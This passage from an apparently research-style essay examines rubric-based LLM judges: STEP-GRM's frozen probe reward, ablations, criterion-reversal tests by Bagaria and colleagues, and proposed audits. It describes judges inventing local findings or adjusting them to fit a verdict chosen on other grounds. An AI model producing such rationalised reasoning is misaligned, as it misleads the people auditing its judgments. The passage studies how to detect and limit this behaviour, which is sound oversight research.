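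The reference rubrics probably come from Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model that annotated the training pairs with criteria and local verdicts, although the training prompt describes them as provided by experts. If so, the judge learns to choose criteria as Qwen3.5 would, which helps only as far as those criteria are good.

The remedy for the local verdicts is a probe, a separate 4B model that reads the instruction, both responses and a single criterion. It never sees the judge's other criteria or its final verdict, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit them. Its parameters are frozen while the judge trains, so the two models can't adapt to each other. The judge's reward is

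$$R=\mathbf{1}(v=v^*)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}(\ell_i=\ell_i^{p})+0.2\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

Here v is the judge's verdict, v* is the label, and m is the number of criteria the judge wrote. For criterion i, ℓ_i is the judge's local verdict and ℓ_i^p is the probe's. R_fmt rewards the correct format.

Suppose A is the better response, and the probe's answers on four criteria are A, A, neither and B. A judgment that marks all four for A and picks A receives a reward of 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. One that agrees with the probe on all four and picks A receives 2.2, so honest verdicts on individual criteria increase the reward. But a judgment that agrees with the probe on all four and picks B receives only 1.2. Unlike the multiplied reward, this sum is still higher for a right verdict with two invented findings than for a wrong verdict with four accurate ones.

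In the ablations, each remedy mainly improved the premise it targets. Removing the reference rubric lowered agreement with human criteria by 6.5 points and local accuracy by 2.4. Removing the probe lowered local accuracy by 9.3 points, to below its level before reinforcement learning, and agreement with human criteria by 2.8. During training without the probe's reward, verdicts kept improving while agreement with the probe dropped sharply. This is good evidence that a judge can learn to adjust its local verdicts to fit its final one.

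Even the full version is hard to trust, because about a third of its local verdicts on matched criteria are wrong. If the errors were independent, all five local verdicts in a five-item rubric would be correct only 12% of the time. The measure excludes criteria with no human match, where errors may be more or less common.

Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, organized the human feedback into reference criteria and calculated both process measures. It is from the same family as the model that annotated the training data, so it may recognize familiar wording more easily than a person would. The judges have only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may misjudge fewer criteria to begin with.

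In a downstream test, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* used several judges to choose preferences for DPO training of Qwen2.5-7B. Training with the 8B version of STEP-GRM raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 51.3% to 56.6% and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 36.2% to 42.1%. The corresponding win rates were 52.9% and 41.3% with Rubric-RM, and 55.1% and 41.5% with a scalar reward model from Skywork. The test did not include an outcome-only version of STEP-GRM, so it does not show whether the better local verdicts caused the gain.

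### Reversing a criterion

A judge can give reasons people agree with even if it chose the winner on other grounds. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. Someone who wants to know if one verdict is right can check a stated reason, such as the claim that an advertisement exceeds 100 characters, whether or not it led to the verdict. Someone who wants to predict how the judge will treat the next pair needs to know what its verdicts depend on. Researchers can investigate this by changing a criterion and seeing whether the verdict changes.

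Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran such a test on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B, gives local verdicts, each on whether a response meets a single criterion. They had Mistral-7B rewrite the criteria to mean the opposite and kept the conversation and response the same. The judge changed its answer in only 16.8% of cases for responses by one model and 32.2% for responses by another, whereas a judge answering at random would have changed in about half.

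In a second test, the criterion stayed the same and Mistral-7B wrote one response to meet it and another to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in 37.7% of 493 pairs, while random verdicts would do so in 25%.

The rewritten texts may have caused some of these failures. If the criterion "recommends 12.5 mg" becomes "recommends 25 mg", a response that names no dose fails both, and the judge is right to give the same answer twice. Bagaria and colleagues checked the pairs by hand but accept that ambiguous criteria and badly constructed responses may have contributed. The judge is also small and dates from 2024.

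Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's answers from the criterion alone, and it did better than chance. This result is weaker evidence of a fault, because most responses will fail a demanding criterion even if the judge reads each one carefully.

RubricBench's results for larger judges are more favourable. These judges gained so much from human-written rubrics that they cannot have ignored them. But *Rubrics Carry the Standard* cites earlier work in which edits that preserved a rubric's criteria still shifted a judge's preferences by up to 27.9%. An auditor who approves a rubric's meaning may therefore not know how a judge will apply its wording.

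Neither Bagaria and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues changed a criterion while the judge was writing its evaluation. Judges like EvalPlanner and DeepSeek-GRM need this test because they have read both responses before they write any criteria. A researcher could stop such a judge after it writes its criteria, reverse the one that seems decisive, and let the judge continue. In another run, the researcher could reword the same criterion without changing its meaning. If the criteria guide the judge, reversing the criterion should often change the verdict, and rewording it should not.

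### What a person can check

The clearest benefit of a separate rubric is that people can correct it before any judging starts. In the savings example, someone who saw that the rubric required a calculation could replace that item with one that requires asking for the interest rate, which would improve every later verdict.

Missing criteria are harder to notice than bad ones, because a list of sensible items doesn't show that something important is absent. The model-written rubrics on RubricBench often had such gaps. People may also change their minds about what matters once they see some responses. Siro and colleagues describe an earlier study, EvalGen, which named this "criteria drift" after observing it when people and models wrote criteria together. A person who approves a rubric may therefore need to review it again after reading a few responses.

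Written local verdicts also let an auditor locate a mistake. In the Tips example, the longest advertisement in Response A has 120 characters with its hashtags and 95 without them. Anyone who disputes the finding that A exceeds the limit can see that it depends on whether hashtags count, and can settle that without judging the responses again. A program could count the characters. For less mechanical criteria, a developer could keep a probe like STEP-GRM's running after training and send a person only the local verdicts where the probe and the judge disagree.

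It is less clear whether written criteria help people catch more errors. Wang and colleagues, Lai and colleagues and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* all compare judges' reasons with references, but none tests people auditing a judge. The closest evidence comes from RubricBench, where two annotators chose the right response far more often with human rubrics than with Gemini's. They were judging responses rather than checking a judge's work, but the result suggests that a poor rubric may not help people notice what it leaves out.

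A direct test would be to show people a set of verdicts, half of them wrong, and ask which ones to overturn. One group would see only the responses and the verdict, a second would also see the criteria and local verdicts, and a third would also see free-form reasoning of the same length instead of the criteria and local verdicts. The researchers would count the errors people caught and the correct verdicts they overturned. Some of the wrong verdicts should come with plausible criteria written to support them, because in those cases a written evaluation could make people trust the verdict more than if they saw it alone.
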